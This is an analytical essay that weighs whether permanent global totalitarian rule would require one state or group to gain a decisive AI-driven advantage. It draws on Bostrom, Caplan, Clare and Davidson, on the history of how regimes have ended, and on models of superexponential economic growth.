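# Does global totalitarian lock-in require one actor to gain a decisive advantage from AI?

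## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

Totalitarian lock-in is a hypothetical future where totalitarian rule becomes so secure that it is very unlikely to end for thousands of years, or ever. No regime has come near this. The Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, lasted four years, and the Nazis lasted twelve. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks still take the idea seriously because advanced AI might protect a regime from the things that ended earlier ones, mainly war, revolt and the death of the leader.

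Accounts of global totalitarian lock-in usually begin with one state, company or faction getting far ahead in AI and turning that lead into overwhelming military or economic strength that nobody can resist. Many writers treat this as the most likely beginning, and people often go on to assume, without noticing, that it is the only possible one.

### Where the claim comes from

Two paragraphs in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* give an early version of the claim. He imagined a stable and intolerant world government that achieves only a small part of what humanity could have achieved. He wrote that a small group could conceivably form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) and chose its goals. Bostrom presented this as one way such a government could form, and did not argue that it was the only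 way.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a fuller case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that two dangers together could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship. The first is domestic: autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes balk at cruelty, but AI systems need not. The second is international. If one country's military alone controlled a vast population of highly capable AI systems, Amodei finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves, and he likens the contest to a war between humans and mice.

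In this argument, automated repression makes the regime totalitarian and hard to overthrow, while the lead over other countries makes it global. The repression doesn't depend on the lead. Amodei accepts later in the essay that several powers with strong AI, none able to beat the others, could each repress its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The most systematic short treatment of totalitarian lock-in is Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which global problems to work on. Clare argues that totalitarianism would ruin the whole future only if such a regime came into being, gained dominance over the world or a large part of it, and then entrenched itself for good.

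- **Global domination.** A totalitarian government gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, for example by building an AI system powerful enough to stop anybody from building another like it. It uses that system against rivals abroad and opponents at home.
- **Drift of centralised power.** Governments strengthen international institutions, perhaps peacefully and democratically, in order to reduce conflict or control dangerous technology. Totalitarian actors then use those same institutions to gather power and keep it.
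- **Collapse of democracy.** Someone inside a free country, or inside a global institution, uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, push rivals aside and become a dictator.
- **One country lost.** The totalitarian government of one large country uses surveillance and AI to make its rule over its own population permanent.

Only global domination requires a decisive advantage by definition. Yet the last step in Clare's estimate of the overall risk, which he puts below 1 percent, is the chance that a would-be ruler achieves a decisive advantage over rivals and then entrenches. A reader could take the claim from this step, but "rivals" may include domestic ones, in which case an advantage within one country could be enough. Or the estimate may leave out the routes on which nobody gains a decisive advantage. The same article also contains the beginnings of a case against the claim, since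 Clare says that a totalitarian actor taking over one of today's great powers, and staying there, "may be the most likely way" totalitarianism could shape the long-term future.

### The terms

A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands the subservience of the whole population and enforces it with surveillance, violence and an imposed ideology, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. Totalitarianism is much narrower than autocracy. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic, but a government can refuse to hold elections without trying to control what everybody thinks.

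Lock-in means that some important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it as a shift from notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run to a situation where far fewer outcomes have any real probability, and gives human extinction as one example. A totalitarian example would be a dictator who hands the army and the police to AI systems built to pursue his goals after his death. The country's future is open while he hesitates, but once the systems are running and nobody can switch them off, most of the alternatives are gone. A regime reaches that point through entrenchment, the process of removing the forces that could end or change it.

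Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* uses another definition, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid it because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. Suppose the AI police in the example have the physical power to depose the regime but their makers built them never to want to. It is unclear whether change is possible in that case, but it is clearly unlikely. If lock-in is a matter of probability, a regime that could be overthrown still counts as locked in when nobody able to overthrow it is at all likely to try.

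They also define something larger, global value lock-in. It happens when powerful actors, who could previously have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. This must last at least millions of years to count as global value lock-in.

That definition does not limit the number of powerful actors. Three hostile blocs could satisfy it if each had fixed its own doctrine and none was likely to abandon it. The definition also does not mention oppression, so a world permanently committed to liberal democracy would qualify too. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single dominant institution when it argues that extreme stability is feasible, but adds that such stability might not need one in practice.

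The remaining terms describe power, and here loose usage does the most damage.

A *lead* is any margin by which one actor's AI, economy or armed forces exceed those of its rivals. Clare cites the Gulf War as a case where a technological edge proved overwhelming. The United States had a large lead over Iraq in precision-guided munitions and computing power, but that lead would not have let it govern China.

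A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all its rivals combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than destruction does. A country with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to ruin another great power without being able to rule it. Still, the holder of a decisive advantage might never have to fight, because a credible threat could be enough.

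An actor has *dominance* if no rival is able to resist it, whether or not it got there by pulling ahead of the others. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an institution could become dominant even if no country was ahead of the others when they founded it. Anyone who later seized control of the institution would then become dominant too.

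This difference is easy to miss, because an actor with dominance can by definition impose its will on everyone else. After the fact, a world dictatorship will therefore always seem to have a decisive advantage. If the claim meant only that, it would be true but uninformative. For the claim to have content, the actor must gain the advantage while it still has rivals, and must overcome them because of it.

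Finally, a *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton. Bostrom thinks a singleton is a plausible result when one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. But he also describes how broad support for one could build gradually, perhaps after a catastrophic war, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars.

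Bostrom's concept of a singleton also covers more than a single government. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who embraces them, as a single agency. On that reading, a world of separate states that all sincerely served one totalitarian creed might already be a singleton, even without a central authority or a conqueror. "Singleton" is therefore a poor substitute for "one regime rules the world".

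### Three meanings of "global"

Writers on this subject do not all have the same outcome in mind, and 80,000 Hours has changed its own definition. Its earlier article, Hilton's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2022), takes the phrase "stable totalitarianism" from the economist Bryan Caplan and uses it for a global totalitarian regime that lasts an extremely long time. Clare's later article applies the phrase to any totalitarian regime that dominates a substantial part of the world and stays in power for centuries or millennia. A permanent dictatorship over a fifth of humanity might therefore count under the later definition but not the earlier one.

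At least three outcomes go by the name of global totalitarianism.

| What "global" means | Example | Is world dominance part of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| One regime rules everyone | A world dictatorship | Yes, by definition |
| Every major state is totalitarian | Several hostile blocs, each a police state | No |
| One regime or bloc holds a large share of the world for good | A great power becomes permanently totalitarian while free countries survive elsewhere | No |

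The choice changes people's estimates a good deal. The researcher David Althaus, replying to Clare's article, agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. He thought it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1 percent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial share and cause suffering on an enormous scale indefinitely. This is partly because he guesses that autocracies produce roughly 20 to 25 percent of world output, so if they never reformed, a coalition of them might control a similar share of the future. Althaus calls this extrapolation naive, but it only assumes that the regimes keep their current share, without a breakthrough or conquest.

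If "global" means that one regime rules everyone, the outcome requires dominance by definition. The remaining question is whether a lead in AI must come first and bring about that dominance, or whether agreement or capture could bring it about instead. If "global" has either of its weaker meanings, the question is more open, because nobody has to dominate the world, and a lead in AI might play a large part, a small one or none.

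### "Necessary" and "most likely"

If a decisive advantage is *necessary*, global totalitarian lock-in cannot happen without one. A single counterexample would disprove this claim. The counterexample may be improbable, but it must be possible for real governments and people, and it must meet all three of Clare's conditions.

That last requirement is stricter than it sounds. A coup in a superpower shows that a regime could emerge, and perhaps entrench itself at home, but not that it would come to rule anyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), another 80,000 Hours article, argues that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government, so even after an AI-assisted coup there might still be "a long path" between seizing one institution and controlling the future. The coup could therefore be a complete counterexample if "global"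 means a large share of the world, but only the first part of one if it means all of it.

One way to test the claim is to ask whether lock-in would still have happened without the AI lead. Suppose a faction takes over a state whose AI already puts it beyond the reach of all other states combined, and then subdues them. Although this began with a takeover, the other states would have held out if the captured state had not had its lead, so the case is consistent with the claim that a decisive advantage is necessary. Now suppose the faction instead takes over a world authority to which most states had already handed their weapons. In this case, the outcome did not depend on any state's AI lead.

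Clare thinks that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, possibly all of them, use advanced AI. He may well be right, but that wouldn't mean anybody has to be *ahead* in AI. On his "one country lost" pathway, the government does not need to invent the technology, because it can buy, copy or steal it years after someone else invents it.

Showing that lock-in could happen without a decisive advantage doesn't refute the claim that a decisive advantage is the *most likely* route. Refuting it requires comparing probabilities, and "most likely" could mean either more likely than any other single route or more likely than all other routes combined. The difference matters if, to use invented numbers, a hundred futures end in lock-in and forty of them begin with a decisive advantage, twenty-five with the capture of a world institution, twenty with separate regimes that entrench themselves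 side by side, and fifteen with a slow loss of public control in many countries. A decisive advantage is then the most common single route, but sixty of the hundred futures reach lock-in without one.

A critic can refute the first reading by finding one alternative that is likelier than a decisive advantage, but to refute the second must show that the alternatives together account for more than half. The second reading is more robust because the first depends on how finely one divides the alternatives. If capture and side-by-side entrenchment in the example are counted as one route, that route overtakes the decisive advantage, forty-five to forty, although nothing about the futures has changed.

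## Why rival states have limited totalitarian rule

The main reason for thinking that a totalitarian regime would have to overpower the rest of the world is that other countries have so often helped to bring such regimes down. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Totalitarian regimes have ended through war, internal resistance or a succession that went wrong.
2. Free rival states cause each of these, or make it worse.
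3. So a regime that is to last indefinitely must first get rid of its free rivals.
4. It can do that only by overpowering them, which takes a decisive advantage.

The list of endings in step 1 comes from Clare's article for 80,000 Hours. The reasoning behind steps 2 and 3 is mostly from the economist Bryan Caplan's book chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Caplan does not accept step 4.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

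Of the three ways totalitarian regimes can end (war, revolt and reform), war is the easiest to document. The Nazis, Mussolini's government, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge all lost power after military defeat. Successful revolts are much harder to find. Caplan points out that Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Reform began later, when conditions were comparatively good. He infers that the regimes could have continued as before, but that new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

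Succession is therefore the important case. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to replace him. He kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. Party leaders now told members that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 ended that discussion but did not bring back mass murder. As these leaders aged, the party ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, the Eastern European satellite regimes collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

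China changed faster. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, played down Maoist ideology and in practice privatised farming.

Caplan thinks the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties could have kept reformers out of power. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. If Caplan is right, totalitarian regimes were short-lived partly because their leaders were careless about who succeeded them, and a later regime could learn from that mistake.

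The sample is small. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point, and North Korea's regime, which dates from 1948, has not ended. Totalitarian rule has also ended in different ways. Germany's regime was destroyed in 1945, whereas China stopped being totalitarian while its Communist Party stayed in power.

### What rivals do to a regime

Rivals can end a totalitarian regime by defeating it in war, as they did to Nazi Germany in 1945. But Hitler started that war and then declared war on the United States, while his generals had favoured a less aggressive policy all along. Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have stayed dictator for life, as the less expansionist Stalin and Mao did. A regime can therefore do a lot to avoid such a defeat, especially if it has nuclear weapons. The rival that defeats it can also be totalitarian,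 as the Soviet Union was when its army took Berlin.

Rivals can also show a regime's officials a richer and freer life. Caplan calls this probably the most important reason why new leaders so often moderated totalitarian policies. In the late Soviet Union, for example, news of Western living standards leaked in despite the censors, and senior officials were especially likely to see the West for themselves. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, he said that the Soviet Union could have carried on, but that the people at the top lost faith in it.

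This is plausible but hard to prove. Western countries were richer than the Soviet Union throughout its existence, and for decades the comparison did little to weaken the party's control. Caplan concedes that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. The men who gave up mass terror after 1953 also had a reason unrelated to the West, since Stalin's terror had killed many people like them.

A regime could shield its officials from such comparisons by closing its borders, but it may then fall behind its rivals. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns shows how long that can take. The shogunate was a feudal military government, not a totalitarian one, but in the 1630s it forbade its subjects to go abroad, and soon afterwards it limited European trade to Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. These restrictions lasted more than two centuries. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo,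 with four American warships that the shogunate had no good means of resisting. A Russian squadron reached Nagasaki the next month with similar demands. The shogunate signed a treaty with the United States in 1854 and fell to domestic opponents in 1868. Russia was an autocracy and the United States was not, but both could put pressure on Japan because they had better ships and guns.

Finally, rivals can shelter exiles. The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in April 1975 and soon began to purge its own ranks. Officers who feared for their lives fled to Vietnam, a one-party Communist state, among them Hun Sen in 1977 and Heng Samrin in 1978. In December 1978 Vietnam helped the exiles form a political front and then invaded. It captured Phnom Penh in January 1979 and put them in charge. The exiles could not have won alone, but they gave Vietnam a Cambodian government to install.

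So any capable rival can exert the pressures of war, technological competition and exile. Only the fourth pressure, the comparison with a better life, depends on what kind of country the rival is, and even that doesn't strictly require a democracy. Caplan notes that many authoritarian governments provide reasonable levels of prosperity and happiness. An official from a totalitarian country might well envy life under one of them.

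In one way this makes step 3 more demanding, because a regime would be unsafe while it had any strong rival, free or not. But what replaces a defeated regime depends partly on who defeats it. Vietnam replaced the Khmer Rouge with another one-party state, though a far less murderous one, and the Soviet Union replaced Nazi rule in eastern Germany with a Communist dictatorship. Unfree states could keep overthrowing one another for centuries without anybody becoming free. Any rival strong enough to survive is a safeguard if "global totalitarianism" means that one regime rules everyone, but if it means that every major state is totalitarian, a rival helps only if it offers a better form of government.

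### Caplan's dilemma and two ways out of it

A totalitarian regime with rivals faces what Caplan calls "the totalitarian dilemma". To last, it needs each generation of leaders to be as committed as the one before, and the safest way to ensure this is to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas. But totalitarian countries already have trouble growing and learning, and a closed one can't borrow ideas from abroad. After a few generations, its neighbours might be able to remove it at little risk to themselves. If it opens up to keep pace, its future leaders will see how others live, which could weaken their commitment.

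Of the ways totalitarian regimes could escape pressure from rivals, Caplan worries most about a world with no free countries left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because nobody would overtake it and its officials would have no direct evidence that life could be better. Stagnation might even help, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only dangerous changes. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states dividing the world between them would also be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. So on his account, a regime might last a long time even with rivals, provided that none of them is free.

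Caplan also doubts that free countries would disappear through conquest. In a footnote, he responds to Bostrom's suggestion that one nation or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. He finds it "highly implausible", given modern communications, that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to realign world politics. He expects any world government to begin democratically but worries that it might later turn totalitarian. One sentence about communications is weak grounds for dismissing an AI lead. Still, the best-known argument for step 3 comes from someone who rejects step 4, because rival states can prevent a lasting totalitarian regime and later unite by agreement, without anyone overpowering them.

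The other way out would leave the rivals where they are. Caplan lists technologies that might solve the succession problem directly:

- brain scans that expose secret sceptics inside the party
- drugs that make people docile without making them much less productive
- genetic tests that keep independent-minded people out of the party, or genetic engineering that stops them from being born
- life extension, so that the leader seldom or never needs replacing

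He expects better surveillance of the public to matter much less, because totalitarian regimes were already very stable while their leaders stayed committed. The danger to these regimes came from party insiders who had stopped believing and kept quiet about it.

A regime with a reliable test of loyalty could send engineers and ministers abroad to learn whatever they liked, test them when they came home, and promote only those who were still loyal. That would remove one half of the dilemma, even with free countries next door. The regime would still have to deter attack and keep its economy from falling too far behind, so step 3 would depend on how hard those two tasks are. The deaths of Stalin and Mao provide little evidence about that.

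### Would an ageless dictator rule for much longer?

If succession ends totalitarian rule, a dictator who never aged should be very hard to remove. Caplan has put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. This is a standard method for estimating how a factor, such as age, changes the chance of an event at a given time. When he used the model to simulate a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age, they stayed in power for only four more years on average, on top of roughly twelve.

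Sandberg argues that relatively few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator is at high risk because he is surrounded by enemies. The risk falls as he eliminates them, stays fairly low for a while, and then slowly climbs, partly because of his age. Most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them, and that threat would remain even if nobody aged.

The four-year figure has since circulated online as an established result. A commenter on *Forever Leaders* (Howard, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, offered it as "actually some data" and linked to another forum comment. But Sandberg described the work as a little statistical model he had been playing around with, and he does not appear to have published it. Without the data and code, nobody else can check which leaders he included or how uncertain the estimate is.

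Even if the figure is right, an average is a poor guide to lock-in. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *Against immortality* argued that if, say, 2 percent of dictators could work out how to hold their countries for a thousand years or more, they would matter far more than the typical dictator. He doubted that the historical data were rich enough to reveal them. Stalin and Mao, who faced no serious internal threat and ruled until they died, are much closer to that group than to the average general who takes power in a coup.

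The figure also doesn't carry over well to a better-defended regime. Suppose, for simplicity, that an ageless ruler runs the same risk of losing power every year. The average reign is then one divided by that risk, so an average reign of sixteen years implies a risk of about 6 percent a year. If the ruler cut the risk to 1 percent, the average reign would be a hundred years, most of which only an ageless ruler could use. Ending ageing adds little to a reign if colleagues are likely to remove the ruler first, but it would add a great deal in a regime that had made such a removal unlikely.

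Some evidence suggests that dictators are getting better at preventing their colleagues from removing them. *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a conference paper by Nyrup, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup tests three explanations and finds most support for two, medical progress and better strategies for holding on to power. If the trend continues, ageing will be the reason a larger share of dictators leave office, and a model fitted to past dictators will understate how much life extension could prolong the rule of future ones.

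Regimes also tend to survive the deaths of their rulers. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and warned that their deaths would probably leave the existing systems in place. A dictator who dies in office has usually kept his followers loyal, and they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges.

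That fits Caplan's cases fairly well, even though it seems to count against his account. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but they demanded less of people and killed fewer of them. A succession may be a good opportunity to end terror even if it is a poor one for democracy, because new leaders can relax their rule without giving up their positions. For totalitarian lock-in, the end of terror is the more relevant change.

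### What the probability estimates can support

Caplan ends his chapter by giving probabilities that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide how to use it | 3% |
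| The same technology, under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The risk in the last two rows is 250 times higher without rival states, but most of that gap comes from the definition of the event. A totalitarian *world government* could hardly exist while the world had as many independent countries as it has today. The remaining 0.1 percent presumably covers odd cases, such as countries that are independent in name only. Caplan could have written down a number close to zero without knowing anything about exiles, defectors or Soviet officials on trips abroad, so the gap is weaker evidence that rivals protect us than its size suggests. Because the estimate covers only a world government, it also leaves out the chance that two hundred independent countries all become totalitarian.

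The 25 percent figure is more of a judgement, because no government has ever ruled the world and there is no record to base it on. Caplan acknowledges that the answers involve "complexity and guesswork", and gives numbers because they make it easier to see where people disagree. If a single world state carries a 25 percent risk and the overall risk is only 5 percent, his figures imply at most a one in five chance that the world unites under one government. In August 2008, he told Econlib readers who feared for their own futures after reading the chapter, "even I'd say you're taking me too seriously."

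Clare estimates something different, the chance over roughly the next century of stable totalitarianism in his broader sense, which includes a regime that dominates only a substantial part of the world. He multiplies three numbers:

- a 25 percent chance that AI and other technologies make permanent entrenchment technically possible
- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group then tries it
- a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed in entrenching their rule

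The product is about 0.3 percent. Clare stresses that he is very unsure of every number in it.

Citing this calculation as evidence that totalitarian lock-in requires a decisive advantage would be circular. The full chance of lock-in is the chance that would-be permanent rulers succeed with a decisive advantage plus the chance that they succeed without one. Clare's 5 percent covers only the first. If a decisive advantage is necessary, the second is zero, but his calculation omits it without showing that it is zero.

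Two of Clare's own pathways, "one country lost" and "drift of centralised power", suggest that the second number is above zero. If an invented figure of 3 percent of attempts succeeded in these ways, the last factor would rise from 5 to 8 percent and the overall risk from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. If the most likely route is the takeover of a great power, as Clare suspects, and his 5 percent excludes such takeovers, the total must be more than double his estimate, or above 0.6 percent. It could still be below 1 percent, so his headline figure might hold, but most of the risk would then come from regimes that never gained a decisive advantage over other states.

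If "rivals" includes domestic ones, the 5 percent estimate may already cover these pathways, but then it doesn't support step 4. It can't independently support step 2 either. Clare says he set it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it is already based in part on the assumption that rivals offer protection.

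## How a lead in AI could grow into dominance

The argument from rivals ends with the claim that a regime can get rid of its rivals only by overpowering them. Caplan doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. Writers who take the possibility more seriously usually describe a self-reinforcing process rather than a single secret invention. In their accounts, a country that starts a few months ahead in AI ends up far ahead in everything that AI can improve.

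### From AI research to industry and weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how some writers expect a lead to grow once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Progress would no longer depend on the number and ability of human experts, and each generation of AI would help to build a better one. Whoever had the best AI would then improve it fastest, so even a small lead would grow at an increasing rate.

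The leader could then turn its AI to other technology. It might develop faster chips early, because a shortage of computing power would slow its research. Industrial growth would follow once AI could run robots as well as it writes software, since robots could build factories that make more robots. The same research and factories could also produce weapons, such as huge coordinated drone swarms, missile defences that stop a nuclear attack, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back.

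Any of these steps could fail. For example, an AI system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the plant to make it.

Economic and military dominance also have different thresholds. A country dominates economically when its share of world output has grown so large that everyone else combined is too small to matter. It dominates militarily when it can defeat all its rivals together with losses it will accept. A country could cross the first threshold without crossing the second. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal. A country with only a third of world output might still achieve military dominance by finding a way to disarm everyone else.

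### Why faster growth could widen the gap

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is the main statement of the economic version of this argument. Davidson begins by observing that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

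AGI could change this by removing the limit that population places on labour. A country today can't turn extra output into more adult workers at will. With AGI, it could spend that output on computers and robots that do the work, then spend what they produce on more machines. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, making growth superexponential. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

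An invented example shows what superexponential growth does to a lead. Let *Y* be a country's output, and let it grow according to

dY/dt = kY², with k = 0.05 and time in years.

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a percentage growth rate of *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If output starts at *Y*₀, it follows the path

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

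| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | about 101 to 1 | 99% |

With equal exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1 throughout.

The follower in this example stays ten years behind the leader. It reaches an output of 4 in year 15 and an output of 20 in year 19, each ten years after the leader did. The gap in output still widens rapidly, because ten years of growth adds far more output later on than it did at first.

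The equation can't hold for long in the real world, since it gives the leader infinite output in year 10. Energy, raw materials or the time it takes to build things would slow growth before then. If the leader stopped growing when its output reached 20, in year 9, and the follower continued on its own path, the follower would catch up in year 19. The leader would have ten years of superiority, and whether that led to lock-in would depend on how it used them.

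Imitation could also stop the leader's relative advantage from growing, but it would have to be very fast. In year 9.9, a follower would need an output of 100 to keep the ratio at 2 to 1, and the leader had reached that level only about five weeks earlier. If copying took a year, the follower would have an output of about 18, and the leader's output would be eleven times as large.

### What the leader would have to do

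The example also leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single economy. If three other countries with an output of 1 each traded freely, their combined output of 3 would grow at 15 percent a year while the leader's grew at 10 percent, so the leader would fall behind. The economic threshold in the Forethought essay is therefore more than half of world output. A country above that threshold could refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them.

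The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share above half, and he notes that Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. A similar increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70 percent. Britain's rise is weak evidence for this, since it took four centuries and never brought Britain near half of world output. By 1900 Britain's economy was smaller than that of the United States, partly because other countries had adopted the same industrial technology.

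A bloc could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half, but without Britain the others would fall below it.

No country or bloc makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised firms in several countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers would struggle to replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third of its previous level. But if the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about nineteen months. He thinks the leader would more likely cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get favourable terms.

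He is more worried about technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the leader to everyone else. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an AI model that reasons at length before answering, a published chart of its performance alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their own AI on the answers of any model whose owner sells access, and take apart any robot they can buy.

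The leading country's own companies would probably help other countries' economies grow. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines superintelligent AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build new robots with German machines. Those robots, and many of the robots they built, would be in Germany. Such sales would make the United States richer but reduce its share of the future world economy. To protect that share, the American government would have to ban them.

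Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely to try is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which could extend its existing controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try, as might a bloc led by China.

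Only some of these cases lead towards totalitarianism. If a bloc of democracies outgrew its authoritarian rivals, someone would still have to turn the bloc into a dictatorship. But a regime that already controls its citizens' trade and travel might find it easier than a democracy would to stop its companies from selling technology abroad. If AI could supply the ideas that a closed country can't get from abroad, a regime with more than half of world output could close its borders and still pull ahead, escaping Caplan's dilemma. A regime with less than half would fall behind faster, making the dilemma worse.

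Members of a bloc would also have to worry about each other. If countries with 51 percent of world output could leave the other 49 percent behind, then a group within the bloc with 26 percent could later do the same to the other 25 percent. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less trouble because its government could stop any region from breaking away. A dictatorship that rules one very large economy is therefore better placed in this respect than an alliance of equals.

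### Making a temporary lead permanent

Economic superiority may not last, as the example with a ceiling on output showed. Once the leader runs out of technology to discover, the others can catch up. In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes (less than a billionth reaches the Earth). A country that made 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's energy could keep its lead even after others copied its technology, because they would lack the resources to match it.

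It's less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and claimed their part. It would get much more only if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, and Davidson leaves open whether that's possible. The possibility that the leader simply takes its existing share and keeps it matters more for lock-in, because it doesn't require one side to win a race outright.

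Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this is unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, before the monopoly ended. He puts the world's productive stock at roughly $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so he expected the company to fall short. He later added that the calculation should start from the more capable AI available after a burst of automated software research, which made the scenario more plausible to him.

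### Could copying keep up?

Critics of the essay replied that it overrated diffusion, mainly because copying takes time. Foreign engineers need months to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how to make it and set up production. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, human engineers could not speed up to match, and a rival's copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Spying would also become harder, because few people would know anything worth stealing once AI systems did the research.

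Davidson answered that the followers would also have powerful AI, either their own or bought from the leader. AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying, since the copier starts with more clues than the inventor had. The disagreement arose partly because the critics had in mind a superintelligent leader and rivals who depended on human engineers, while Davidson assumed that the leader and its rivals would all have capable AI.

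He conceded that a six-month lag might be too long if AI progress became fast enough. Rivals' AI might then be so much worse than the leader's that they couldn't copy new technology in time. But he expected the rapid improvement in software to end eventually, after which rivals would get AI about as good as the leader's. If rebuilding industry took many more years, they could still catch up. The critics thought the software and industrial stages would overlap, and that by the time rivals had equally good AI, the leader would already own most of the useful machinery.

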